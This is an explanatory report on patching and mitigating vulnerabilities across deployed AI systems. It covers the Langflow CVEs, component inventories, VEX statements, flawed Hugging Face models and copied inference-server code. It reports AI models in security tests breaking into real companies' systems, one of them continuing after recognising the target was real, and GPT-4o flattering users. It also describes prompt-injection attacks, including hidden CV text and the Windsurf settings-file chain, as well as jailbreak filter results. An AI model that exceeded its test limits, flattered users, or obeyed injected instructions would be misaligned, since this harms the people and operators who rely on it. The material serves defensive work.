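# Remediating vulnerabilities across deployed AI systems: deadlines, binding directives and proof of closure

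## Why does one flaw in a shared part create so many separate repairs?

Vulnerability remediation means removing a known security flaw from the computer systems that contain it. Software companies have done this for decades through patch management, in which they correct the flawed program and publish a new version for customers to install. AI systems need the same work because hardly any organisation builds one from scratch. A company that wants a chatbot for its customers will usually take a language model from one supplier and the software that connects the model to its databases from another, and add only a small amount of its own code. Thousands of other organisations use the same parts. The maker of a flawed part can correct it once, but the correction then has to reach every copy, and the copies belong to different owners who run different versions with different settings.

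A single part can be used very widely. Applications use the LiteLLM library to send requests to many different language models. In March 2026, after attackers had put malicious code into LiteLLM's packages, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz reported that the library was present in 36% of the cloud environments they monitor, according to Help Net Security's *CISA sounds alarm on Langflow RCE, Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026).

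### The layers of a deployed AI system

A shared component is any part that many AI systems use. The table lists the layers of a typical system from bottom to top. Not every system has all of them.

| Layer | What it does | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Turns an input into an output, using numerical weights that it learned in training | Its developer; the holder of a downloaded copy can change that copy only |
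| Fine-tuned variant | A base model with further training on a company's own examples | The company that did the further training |
| Inference server | Loads the model into memory and answers requests to it | The maker writes new versions; whoever runs the server installs them |
| Agent framework | Lets the model work through a task in several steps and call tools on the way | The maker writes new versions; whoever runs the framework installs them |
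| Tool connectors | Link the model to mail, files, databases and outside services | The connector's maker, and the operator, who can switch it off |
| Filters | Check inputs and outputs and block what the owner forbids | The filter's maker, and the operator, who sets how strict it is |
| Application | The part that people see, with the company's own rules and data | The company that built it |

Control of these layers falls to the maker of a component, the builder who assembles components into a product, and the operator who runs the product and holds its passwords and data. One firm may fill all three roles, but often they belong to separate parties who don't know each other. The maker then knows about the flaw but has no list of the people who downloaded the component. The operator can access the machine but may never have heard of the component, because the builder chose it.

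### The repair cycle

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make a system do what its owner forbids. Most discussed here are in code. A model can also have flaws in its learned behaviour, such as following hostile instructions hidden in a document, and correcting a line of code will not remove these flaws.

A known software vulnerability normally gets a CVE, a public identifier that everyone can use to refer to it. The software's maker publishes an advisory, which describes the flaw and lists the affected versions, and a patch, which is the corrected code. Remediation is a change that removes the vulnerability from a system. Mitigation, such as blocking outside access to the flawed part of a server, makes the vulnerability harder to exploit or less harmful but leaves it in place. Closure is the decision to end the case for one system because the ordered work is complete.

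The work runs in this order:

1. Disclosure: the finder tells the maker, who prepares a patch and publishes an advisory.
2. Scoping: operators work out which of their systems contain an affected version.
3. Order and deadline: somebody with authority, inside the organisation or above it, requires the work by a certain date.
4. Repair: the operator installs the patch, or mitigates until there is one.
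5. Verification: somebody checks the system itself to see whether the flaw is gone.
6. Closure: the operator, or whoever gave the order, shuts the case.
7. Reopening: if the patch turns out to be incomplete, or attackers find another way to the same weakness, the case opens again.

Disclosure happens once for everybody, and one authority can send the same order to many organisations. Everything else in the list happens separately at each installation, which is why one flaw needs so many repairs.

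### Langflow, 2025 to 2026

Langflow is an open-source agent framework. Its users drag components onto a canvas and connect them into a "flow", such as a chatbot that looks up answers in a company's files. Each component is backed by Python code that any logged-in user can edit and run, and Langflow does not confine that code to a sandbox, an isolated area that limits the harm it can do. Sunkavally (2025), in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, calls this remote code execution "as a feature". Security therefore depends heavily on the login, since a stranger who gets past it can run any program on the server.

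Sunkavally's company, Horizon3, found a way around it within minutes of opening the source code. Langflow had an endpoint (an address at which a server accepts requests) for checking whether a piece of Python was valid. The endpoint required no login and passed what it received to `exec()`, the Python command that runs text as a program. It processed only imports and function definitions and never called the functions, but Python evaluates some parts of a definition, such as default values, when it reads them, so an attacker could put commands there. Horizon3 reported the flaw on 22 February 2025. The maintainers released version 1.3.0, which added a login requirement to the endpoint, on 31 March, and the identifier CVE-2025-3248 became public on 7 April. Two days later a third party published a working exploit.

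On 5 May 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of vulnerabilities that attackers have already used. Federal civilian agencies had until 26 May to act, according to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD, 2025). No one else was required to act, and attackers kept using the flaw. *Same Target, Different Playbooks* (Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, 2026) describes an intruder who used it on 22 April 2026, more than a year after the patch, to break into a decoy server set up by the researchers' company, VulnCheck. The intruder later used the server to mine cryptocurrency.

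The security researcher Aviral Srivastava found the second flaw by studying the repair of the first. He explains on HackerNoon that he starts an audit by reading what the developers have already fixed, then looks for the same pattern elsewhere. Langflow lets a user make a flow public so that anybody with the link can chat with it, which means the endpoint behind public flows cannot require a login. Srivastava noticed that this endpoint also accepted an optional `data` field, in which the caller could send their own flow in place of the stored one. The server would build that flow and run its code through the same `exec()` call as in the first flaw. Requiring a login, the 2025 remedy, would have broken every public chatbot, so the maintainers had to stop the endpoint from accepting flows from outside.

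Srivastava reported the flaw to Langflow's maintainers on 25 February 2026. They acknowledged the report about two weeks later and merged a fix the same day, but they closed the advisory without publishing it. He explained that without a public advisory and a CVE, automatic alerts do not go out and projects that use Langflow cannot track the problem. The maintainers agreed. OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026), a copy of the advisory record, gives the publication time as 20:05 UTC on 17 March.

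The first attack came at 16:04 UTC the next day, 19 hours and 59 minutes later. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports that it hit decoy servers the security company had put online within hours of the advisory. Nobody had yet published exploit code, and Sysdig concludes that the attackers worked from the text of the advisory, which named the endpoint and described the mechanism. It is hard to get thousands of strangers to repair a flaw without publishing it, but here publication also helped the attackers. The official CVE record did not reach NVD until 20 March, so an operator who relied on that database learned of the flaw more than a day after the first attack.

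CISA added CVE-2026-33017 to the KEV catalogue on 25 March, with a deadline of 8 April. NVD's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reproduces the required action: apply the vendor's mitigations, follow the government's guidance for cloud services, or stop using the product. Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns* (2026) advised administrators to upgrade to version 1.9.0, which would have been remediation, or to disable or restrict the endpoint, which is mitigation. The option to stop using the product mattered because version 1.9.0 had no stable release yet.

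Operators could get version 1.8.2. Its release notes mentioned a fix for the flaw, and both NVD and GitHub's advisory database listed it as patched. Some users asked for a ready-made Docker image of it so that they could upgrade to a safe version, and got one. Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, searched the code changes in 1.8.2 and could not find the fix. They then ran the exploit, by then public, against the Python package and the Docker image, and it worked on both. Their article appeared on 26 March, one day into the federal deadline period, and the maintainers confirmed that the fix would come with 1.9.0. In the meantime, the researchers recommended a nightly development build, on which the exploit failed.

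Langflow (2026) announced version 1.9 on 13 April, five days after the deadline, and NVD lists every earlier version as affected. A federal agency could therefore comply on time by restricting the endpoint, running a development build or switching Langflow off, but not by installing a stable release. An agency that had installed 1.8.2 and closed the case had to reopen it. Its own records would not have revealed the mistake, because the version number matched what the public databases recommended at the time.

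The third flaw let attackers bypass the first repair. Langflow has an automatic login function, on by default according to Srivastava, which gives a token with full administrator rights to anybody who can reach the server. MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Auto-Login Bypass and Code Validation* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-9198, describes an attacker who obtains such a token and uses it at the code-checking endpoint, the same one that had received a login requirement in 2025. The record covers versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 in their default configuration. An operator who had installed 1.3.0 in 2025 and left the settings alone was therefore still open to attack at that endpoint. Another operator with the same version but automatic login switched off was not exposed to this route, which is one reason why a count of version numbers gives only a rough idea of how many repairs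 are due.

The CVE record became public on 17 July 2026, and version 1.10.1 fixed the flaw. The record dates CISA's catalogue entry to 4 August, while The Hacker News (2026) gives 5 August. Agencies had until 7 August. CISA had allowed 21 days for the first flaw and 14 for the second, but three for this one. Falcon Internet's *CVE-2026-9198* links the three-day period to a newer directive, BOD 26-04.

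Operators often have to replace keys as well as install a new version. Langflow servers usually hold keys to other services, such as model providers and cloud companies, and in March the intruders on Sysdig's decoys went for those keys within hours. A patch does not disable a stolen key, so someone has to cancel it at the service that issued it and replace it. Sunkavally cites Censys, an internet-scanning company, which counted more than 500 Langflow servers open to the internet in April 2025. If each held keys to four outside services (an assumption, for illustration), one flaw would require 500 updates and up to 2,000 new keys. The stolen secret could also be Langflow's own. CVE-2026-33497 let strangers read the key the server uses to sign login tokens, and CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) tells operators to upgrade first and then replace that key.

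Langflow also kept needing new repairs. Reiter and colleagues list 12 Langflow vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, 11 of them for the first time in 2026. Only six of the 12 were in CISA's catalogue. *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported attacks on another, CVE-2026-0768, on 1 September. *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that version 1.13.0 had fixed two more critical flaws by November.

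### Hosted and self-run systems

Much of this work disappears when one company runs the shared part for everybody. A provider that offers a model over the internet can replace the model or tighten a filter on its own machines, and every customer's next request goes to the changed service. Customers don't have to install anything, but they also have little means of checking what the provider did.

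An operator's downloaded copy of software or model weights does not change when the maker publishes a new version. Other companies may also have trained their own variants from the flawed weights. Correcting the base model does not correct those variants, so each company has to repeat its training on the new base or find another remedy.

Operators also have good reasons to hesitate before updating. Langflow recommends trying each new version in a separate environment before upgrading the main installation, in case something breaks. Version 1.9 combined the security fix with a built-in assistant, new deployment tools and new names for two of the basic data types, so an operator who wanted only the fix had much more to test.

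A hosted service needs only one repair, but all of its customers are exposed until the host makes it. A fourth Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-55255, is an example. It let a logged-in user run somebody else's flow, with the owner's credentials, just by supplying the flow's identifier. On a server with a single owner, this gave an attacker nothing that CVE-2026-33017 did not already offer, as Sysdig's researchers explain in Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026). On a hosted service with many customers, it was much more serious because it let one customer reach into another's account.

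Many organisations run the agent framework themselves and call a hosted model from it. The model's provider can update its own service but cannot patch the framework on the customer's server. Responsibility for patching can also shift. On 9 April 2026 DataStax, the IBM company behind Langflow, removed the hosted version from its Astra cloud platform and pointed users to the open-source edition. DataStax's *Astra DB Serverless release notes* record the change without giving a reason. A customer who followed that advice the same day took over patching from DataStax and started with a stable release that NVD lists as vulnerable to CVE-2026-33017.

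## How does an organisation find every system that has the flaw?

An operator who reads a Langflow advisory has to work out which of the organisation's machines run Langflow, and which versions. The operator can do this quickly only if the organisation already has an inventory.

### From an advisory to a list of repairs

An organisation first lists its servers, laptops, cloud accounts, models, and the services that other companies host for it. Each entry needs an owner who has the authority and the passwords to change the system. The organisation compiles the list from cloud providers' records, management software on staff computers, network scans and invoices. These sources rarely agree, and the differences are worth investigating. For example, if a server appears in a network scan but not in anyone's records, probably nobody is patching it.

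The next step is to list the components inside each asset in a software bill of materials, which is a machine-readable inventory. It gives each component's name, version and supplier, and often a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents that changes if the file changes. It can also record which component brought in which others, which matters because much of a program's content arrives indirectly. For example, a company may install an agent framework that in turn installs the LiteLLM library, though nobody at the company chose LiteLLM. The two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can also describe AI systems. An AI bill of materials lists models and datasets, and sometimes prompts. For a model, the most useful entries are its exact revision and the base model it was derived from.

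A supplier's bill of materials describes the product as shipped. An operator who has since upgraded parts of the product needs a new list, usually from a scan of the installed system. But a scan can miss a component that a supplier built into its product, such as a copy of the PHP language inside an appliance.

Tools for finding flawed models lag behind those for ordinary software. A developer who uses a package with a known flaw can get an automatic warning from a service such as Dependabot. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) reports that equivalent warnings for models don't exist or are immature, and that AI bills of materials still record little about security or origin.

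Once the components are listed, the operator compares their names and versions with the advisory. A software advisory normally gives only a range of versions, whereas an airworthiness directive can identify individual parts by serial number. The range may be wrong, as it was for Langflow 1.8.2. If it is corrected, an operator with a good inventory can repeat the comparison within minutes, without accessing any of the machines.

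The last thing to check is reachability, which is whether an attacker's input can get to the flawed code in a particular installation. For Langflow's July 2026 flaw, this depended on the automatic login setting. Reachability is a good guide to which systems to repair first, but a weaker reason to leave a system unrepaired, because someone may later change the setting without knowing that the system's protection depended on it.

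### VEX statements

The buyer of a finished product usually has no access to its source code and so can't judge reachability. The supplier can judge it and report the result in a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, a machine-readable record that lists a product, a vulnerability and one of four statuses: not affected, affected, fixed, or under investigation.

A supplier that declares a product "not affected" has to explain why. The standard reasons are that the component is not in the product, that the component is there but the flawed code is not, that the flawed code never runs, that an attacker cannot control what reaches it, or that the product has built-in protection against the attack. A supplier that declares a product "affected" should tell customers what to do.

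A supplier's statement on whether its product has the flaw can spare thousands of customers the same analysis. However, the supplier has a commercial interest in answering "not affected", and most customers cannot check the answer. The statement covers only the versions it names, as the supplier shipped them. If a supplier has published no statement, customers cannot infer from this whether the product is affected.

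In late April 2026, a hypothetical insurance company checks its six systems for CVE-2026-33017, a flaw in every version of Langflow before 1.9.0.

| System | Inventory entry | Further evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer chatbot | Langflow 1.8.2 | Open to the internet | Affected; repair first |
| Claims test server | Langflow 1.6.0 | Internal network only | Affected; repair next |
| Document search (bought) | Langflow 1.8.1, from the supplier's bill of materials | VEX: not affected, flawed code not present | No repair; keep the statement |
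| Helpdesk assistant (bought) | No bill of materials | No VEX statement | Unknown; ask the supplier |
| Marketing chatbot | Langflow 1.9.0 | Version includes the fix | Not affected |
| Translation service | No Langflow | None needed | Not affected |

A search for "Langflow" finds four systems. The company can rule out the marketing chatbot by its version number and the document search by its VEX statement, which leaves two to repair. The search misses the helpdesk assistant because the company has no list of its components. The assistant belongs with the two repairs as an open case until the supplier answers.

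If the marketing chatbot still had Langflow's default settings in July, when CVE-2026-9198 became public, it would go back on the list. The company could find it again with one query if it kept its component lists.

### Flawed models under new names

Matching depends on names, but anyone can download an open model, train it further and publish the result under a different name. Nguyen and colleagues measured how far flawed models spread this way and in other ways.

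A model counted as vulnerable if Insights DB, a database run by the security company Protect AI, had flagged it as of January 2026. The database holds results from scans of Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. It flags files that can run hidden code when a program loads them or while the model is running, and models whose structure contains a backdoor, so that a particular input triggers manipulated output. By this measure, 16,977 models were vulnerable.

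Many of the flags concern pickle, a Python format for saving objects. Opening a pickle file can run commands that someone has put inside it, so loading a model saved this way can compromise the computer. Saving the same weights in SafeTensors, a format that holds no executable code, removes this risk without retraining.

The researchers searched public code on GitHub for the exact names of the flagged models. They then used Hugging Face's records to find derived models, and applications on Spaces, the site's hosting service.

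| Where flagged models turned up | Flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| As the base of a fine-tuned model | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models with 22,963 downloads |
| Applications on Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

Most of the packages were container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. Someone who installs one may receive a flagged model, or code that fetches it, without seeing the model's name.

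One small model for judging the sentiment of a text, listed in the study as *lxyuan/distilbert-student*, appeared in 449 repositories and 82 Spaces applications. Developers had fine-tuned it into 24 other models. Only four of those had moved to SafeTensors, and Hugging Face's scanners had not examined most of the 24. The database had flagged 43 of the 419 derived models overall, but the other 376 are not necessarily safe, because some may not have been scanned.

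Not all of the 5,040 repositories are systems open to attack. A model's name can appear in a file even if the program never loads the model, and the most frequently mentioned model, with 976 references, was one that Hugging Face uses for automated tests. The flags come from an automatic scanner, which makes mistakes. The search also missed real uses because it could not cover private code or names that a program assembles while it runs.

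A closer look at part of the sample gives better evidence of risk. The researchers took 1,156 Python files, left out test code, and looked for places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way relevant to its particular flaw. In 553 of the 554 places they found, the conditions for the flaw were present, often because the developer had omitted or disabled a safeguard that the loading function offered. They did not run the programs, so these are possible but unconfirmed routes for an attack. Across all the usage patterns they extracted, they found no code that checked a model's hash or origin before loading it.

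An organisation can run the same search on its own private code and use hashes to find renamed copies, since renaming a model doesn't change the hash of its weight file. Fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the hash, so the only link back to the base model is a written record. Nguyen and colleagues relied on the "base model" tag on each Hugging Face page, but a publisher can leave that tag out. A company that trains its own variants can avoid the problem by recording the exact base model when it trains them.

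### Code copied between projects

A bill of materials lists whole components, so it can miss a vulnerability in forty lines of code that a programmer copied from another project.

The security company Oligo found the same flaw in inference servers from different projects. A large model often needs several processes or machines, which exchange messages while they work. Some servers sent these messages through a library called ZeroMQ and unpacked them with pickle, so anybody who could reach the connection could run commands on the machine. Oligo traced the flaw from project to project and found that developers had copied files, sometimes line for line. It named the pattern ShadowMQ.

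The Hacker News (2025) traces the flaw to CVE-2024-50050 in Meta's Llama framework. eSecurity Planet's *ShadowMQ* lists six affected projects: Meta's Llama Stack, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, vLLM, SGLang and Modular Max. An operator who searched an inventory for CVE-2024-50050 would have found only Llama Stack. Three of the others later received their own identifiers, which Cyberwarzone lists as CVE-2025-30165 (vLLM), CVE-2025-23254 (TensorRT-LLM) and CVE-2025-60455 (Modular Max). Matching against advisories cannot find a copy of the flaw until that copy has its own identifier, even if the bill of materials is complete.

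Each project also needed its own repair. Meta could correct its own code, but the correction did not change the copies, because a copied file has no link to its source. NVIDIA had to release version 0.18.2 of TensorRT-LLM, and Modular had to change its own server.

A thorough description of these servers would list both ZeroMQ and pickle, but that isn't enough to identify the flaw, because plenty of software uses either one safely. The flaw came from combining them, so someone has to search the source code for the place where a program receives a message and unpacks it with pickle. An operator can do this for open-source servers and its own code. For a closed product, it has to ask the supplier whether the product contains this pattern, rather than whether it contains the component named in the advisory.

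### AI tools that staff installed themselves

Some systems are missing from the inventory because the people who maintain it don't know about them. A developer can install an agent framework on a laptop with a single command, and someone in sales can connect an AI note-taker to the company calendar through a personal account. Security teams call this shadow AI. The person who set up the tool may not follow security news and may have given it access to mail or customer files.

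Each search method finds a different part of the AI systems a company uses. Management software on company laptops can list installed programs and browser extensions. Network logs show connections to known AI services but little about what staff sent there. The company's mail and login systems record which outside applications employees have granted access, and expense claims show subscriptions. A scan of the company's own internet addresses can find a forgotten server. None of these methods will find a tool used on a personal laptop over a home connection.

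The remaining source is the staff. People have little reason to declare a tool if they expect to lose it or get into trouble, so a company that wants a complete list may do better to offer a quick route to approval. This matters most in the days after an advisory, when an honest answer to "does anybody here use Langflow?" is more useful than a disciplinary case.

### One testing supplier and four AI developers

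A complete list of an organisation's own systems still leaves out those its contractors run for it. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all learned that their models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. All four had used the same testing company, Irregular, which assesses what models can do in cyberattacks before the models are released.

The fault was a misconfigured test environment, not a vulnerability in a product, but as with a flawed component, each of the one supplier's customers needed to find out whether it had used the faulty part. Models were supposed to work inside a simulation. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the models were told that they had no internet access when they did, and in a small number of runs they mistook real systems for part of the exercise.

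| Developer | How it found out | When it knew | Public statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own review of test records | 24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI | Irregular told it | 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Irregular told it | Late July, by Irregular's account | 5 August |
| Google | Irregular told it | End of July | 18 September |

Anthropic found the problem after OpenAI disclosed a different one. On 21 July, OpenAI reported that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic began reviewing its own tests two days later. Anthropic went through 141,006 runs and found the problem in six, which made up three incidents, the earliest from April. It told Irregular on 27 July.

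OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular notified it on 29 July, two days after Anthropic's message. Meta's statement, quoted in CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*, names Irregular as the source of the news but gives no date. The "late July" in the table comes from The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, in which Irregular confirmed that it had informed the relevant developers then. Anthropic says that it informed Irregular.

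Two other incidents from the same weeks do not belong on the list. The Hugging Face break-in happened in a different test environment, and OpenAI states that it was separate. The UK's AI Security Institute also found that models from OpenAI and another developer had gone beyond the limits of its tests, but the institute ran those tests itself and had deliberately switched on internet access. OpenAI described that case and the Irregular case in the same post, so counting announcements would give the wrong number of incidents.

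Whether the four developers had "one issue" depends on what counts as the flaw. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the public disclosures to a single evaluation scenario, and focuses on one in which an invented company's name matched a real web address. OpenAI's case fits that description, as does one of Google's three. But Anthropic reports that its three incidents came from three different scenarios, and a matching company name explains only the first. All three involved the open internet connection. A customer that searched its records for the scenario with the matching name would have missed two of Anthropic's three incidents, much as a search for Meta's CVE number misses the copied code in other inference servers.

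The incidents were also hard to spot in the records. According to Irregular, they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Ordinary monitoring tools are of limited use because the models are meant to carry out attacks in these tests, so the tools flag legitimate attacks too. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either.

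Google took the longest to disclose its incidents. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google did not think the incidents required public disclosure and confirmed them only after a report in the Wall Street Journal. Google's position has some merit, because the public had nothing to repair. Google says it made sure the three companies knew, and Irregular says it had fixed the fault before Anthropic's announcement on 30 July.

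But Irregular's other customers had a reason to want the information. In *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Martin (2026) asked the company on 7 August whether the publicly known developers were the only ones affected. A spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and declined to give details. Google had known for about a week by then. A customer that had heard nothing from Irregular could not tell whether its tests were clean or Irregular had not yet checked them. The Record noted that Irregular's later post still gave no total number of incidents.

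Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that a single misconfigured environment is a supplier management problem, whereas four separate losses of control would have revealed more about the models. This fits the evidence on how the models got out, but not everything they did afterwards. Of the three Anthropic models, the oldest carried on after recognising that its target was real, and the newest stopped.

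Customers may find it hard to establish, months later, whether their own tests ran in the faulty environment. *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary in SC Media, proposes that contracts require the testing company to keep a record of each evaluation, like the records software teams keep of which version ran, with which settings and with whose approval. If the company later discovered a fault, it could then tell each customer whether that customer's runs had used the affected configuration. Such a notice would do for a service roughly what a VEX statement does for a product. Anthropic could check its own runs because it had the transcripts, but a customer that receives only a final report has to rely on the testing company's records.

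## What counts as a repair, and what if the flaw is in the model itself?

Once an operator knows which systems contain a flaw, it has to decide what to do about each one. Operators usually fix software by installing a corrected version, but sometimes none exists. A flaw in a model's learned behaviour can rarely be corrected this way.

### Repairs for ordinary software

| Option | Does it remove the flaw? | What can go wrong |
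|---|---|---|
| Patch | Yes, if the correction is complete | The new version breaks something, or lacks the fix, like Langflow 1.8.2 |
| Configuration change | Only if the setting itself was the flaw | Somebody changes the setting back |
| Disabling a feature | No, the flawed code stays on the machine | Users lose the feature, and attackers may find another way to the code |
| Isolation, such as blocking outside access | No | An attacker who gets inside the network can still reach the system |
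| Removal | Yes | Users lose the product, and any stolen keys still work |

A configuration change can be a complete repair when the configuration itself is the flaw. For example, setting a new password solves the problem when a server lets strangers in because its owner kept the default one. If the flaw is in the code, a setting can only block one route to it, as switching off Langflow's automatic login did in July 2026.

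Some patches don't work until developers also change their own code or settings. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect models to outside tools and data, and the MCP project publishes toolkits for building these connectors. On 20 October 2026 the project published five advisories for its TypeScript toolkit. For three of them, according to the German site KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026), the update has no effect until developers make such changes. One of the three flaws let a server accept login tokens meant for a different service. A scan that only compares version numbers would count that server as repaired as soon as the developer installed the update.

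### Repairs for a flaw in a model

A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights, and nobody can find and correct by hand the few that make it follow a hostile instruction. Developers and operators have six main options, including changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that an application gives the model before each conversation. The speeds in the table are approximate.

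| Change | Speed | Reach | Side effects | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Weeks or months | Users of the hosted model; owners of downloaded copies only if they install the new weights | High cost; unrelated behaviour may change | The developer, or anyone who holds the weights, for their own copy |
| Input or output filter | Hours for a blocked phrase, weeks for a trained filter | Every request that passes through it | Blocks some harmless requests; adds cost and delay | Provider, builder or operator |
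| Changed system prompt | Minutes to hours | Every conversation that starts with that prompt | May change the tone or content of other answers | Whoever controls the prompt, usually the builder |
| Fewer tool permissions | Minutes to hours | The installations where somebody changes them | The system can do less | Builder or operator |
| Return to an earlier version | Hours to days | Users of the hosted model, or one downloaded copy | Loses improvements; may bring back old flaws | Whoever runs the model |
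| Withdrawal | Minutes to hours | Users of the hosted model, but not downloaded copies | Applications that depend on the model stop working | The provider; an operator can stop its own use |

Of these options, only retraining can correct the current model's behaviour. Going back to an earlier version removes a flaw only if a later update introduced it. Withdrawing the model removes the flaw but also ends everything the model was used for.

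Filters, system prompts and permissions are mitigations, because they leave the model as easy to mislead as before. A system prompt is more text for the model to read, and an attacker's text may outweigh it. Permissions are more dependable because they work outside the model. An incoming message can't make an e-mail assistant send mail if the assistant has no means of sending it.

A customer of a hosted model can add a filter, change its own prompt and cut permissions without asking anyone. It can't retrain the model, and it can return to an earlier version only if the provider still offers one.

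### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI used two of these changes one after the other. On Friday 25 April it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. No attacker was involved, so this was a fault rather than a vulnerability, but a provider would repair a vulnerability the same way.

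OpenAI described its response in a post of 2 May 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. By Sunday the company had concluded that there was a problem with the model's behavior. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users by OpenAI's count, and none of them had to install anything.

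The fault came from retraining, in which OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer agreeable answers, and the new signal weakened the one that had limited flattery. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a small user trial, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Any developer who retrains a model to remove one flaw risks creating another.

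OpenAI's rollback also removed the update's improvements, including fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory. It worked because the fault was only days old and the previous version didn't have it. Rolling back can't fix a flaw that every earlier version shares, such as prompt injection.

A central change does not always reach everyone. Many providers let business customers stay on a dated snapshot of a model so that their applications behave predictably. Those customers keep the flaw until they move to another version or the provider retires the old one.

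### Why prompt injection may have no complete fix

In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into text that a model will read, and the model follows them. Suppose a recruiter uses a system in which a model scores job applications. One applicant adds hidden text to a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate, and the model does so. The example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

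The post compares the problem with SQL injection, a common flaw in websites for years. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types into a search box, the visitor can type SQL and get the database to run it. Parameterised queries prevent this completely by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command, whatever it contains.

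A language model has no such separation. It receives the recruiter's instructions and the applicant's CV as one sequence of tokens (fragments of text), from which it predicts the next token. Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions, mark which parts are data, or try to detect attacks. In David C's view, these methods all impose a distinction that the technology itself doesn't make, so prompt injection may never have a fix as complete as the parameterised query.

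The argument is about how current models work. It doesn't prove that no future design could keep instructions and data apart, and David C hedges it accordingly. But experience with an older problem supports the pessimism. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that an image classifier gives the wrong answer. Researchers have studied them for more than a decade and made little progress against them.

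### Keeping the risk within limits

Ordinary computing also has flaws that nobody can fully repair. Sinha and colleagues cite Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors, and the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the networks that make up the internet. The protocol is insecure by design but too widely used to replace. Engineers block known attacks, make new ones harder to carry out, and add other defences around the weak part. Sinha and colleagues argue that a secure system can contain insecure components if it has the right controls.

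They also suggest a way to record such flaws. Besides CVEs, security databases use CWE labels for general types of weakness. Prompt injection would be the type, and each way of exploiting it in a particular product would be a separate vulnerability. An organisation can't order its staff to fix prompt injection, but it can order them to stop one application from acting on injected text in a particular way, then check whether they have.

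OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes an attack on Windsurf, an AI tool for programmers. A web page served Windsurf's model a hidden instruction. The model then edited a settings file, which made the programmer's computer run the attacker's command without another click. The flaw has its own identifier, CVE-2026-30615. Requiring the user's approval before any change to that file would close the automatic route, even though the model would still be open to prompt injection. Some risk would remain because users sometimes approve changes without reading them.

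David C recommends such limits, enforced by ordinary software rather than by the model. One simple rule is that a model reading text from someone should have no more privileges than that person. A company wouldn't let a stranger send messages from its accounts, so it shouldn't let a model that reads strangers' e-mail do so either.

The NCSC post also cites CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) that applies the idea more flexibly. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted documents but can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks actions that break the rules, such as sending a confidential file to an address taken from a stranger's e-mail. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for AI agents, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with a provable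 security guarantee, a fairly modest drop from the 84% that an unprotected system completed.

These designs restrict what a system does with a model's output, but they can't guarantee that the output is right. In the recruitment example, the applicant wants a high score and the model is used to give scores, so there is no permission to remove. The employer could have a person read the applications, or not use a language model for this task. David C recommends the second option wherever a system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

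### How well filters work

Filters work well against some attacks. In early 2025 Anthropic tested a pair of filters, called constitutional classifiers, against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to give forbidden answers. On 10,000 machine-written attempts, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They required 23.7% more computing, and in a public challenge that February four participants still got through all eight levels. In January 2026 Anthropic reported on a new version that examines the question and the answer together. A first check that uses little computing screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second check that uses more. The new version refused 0.05% of ordinary requests, and Anthropic reported strong protection after 1,700 hours of attempted attacks. All of these results are Anthropic's reports on its own product.

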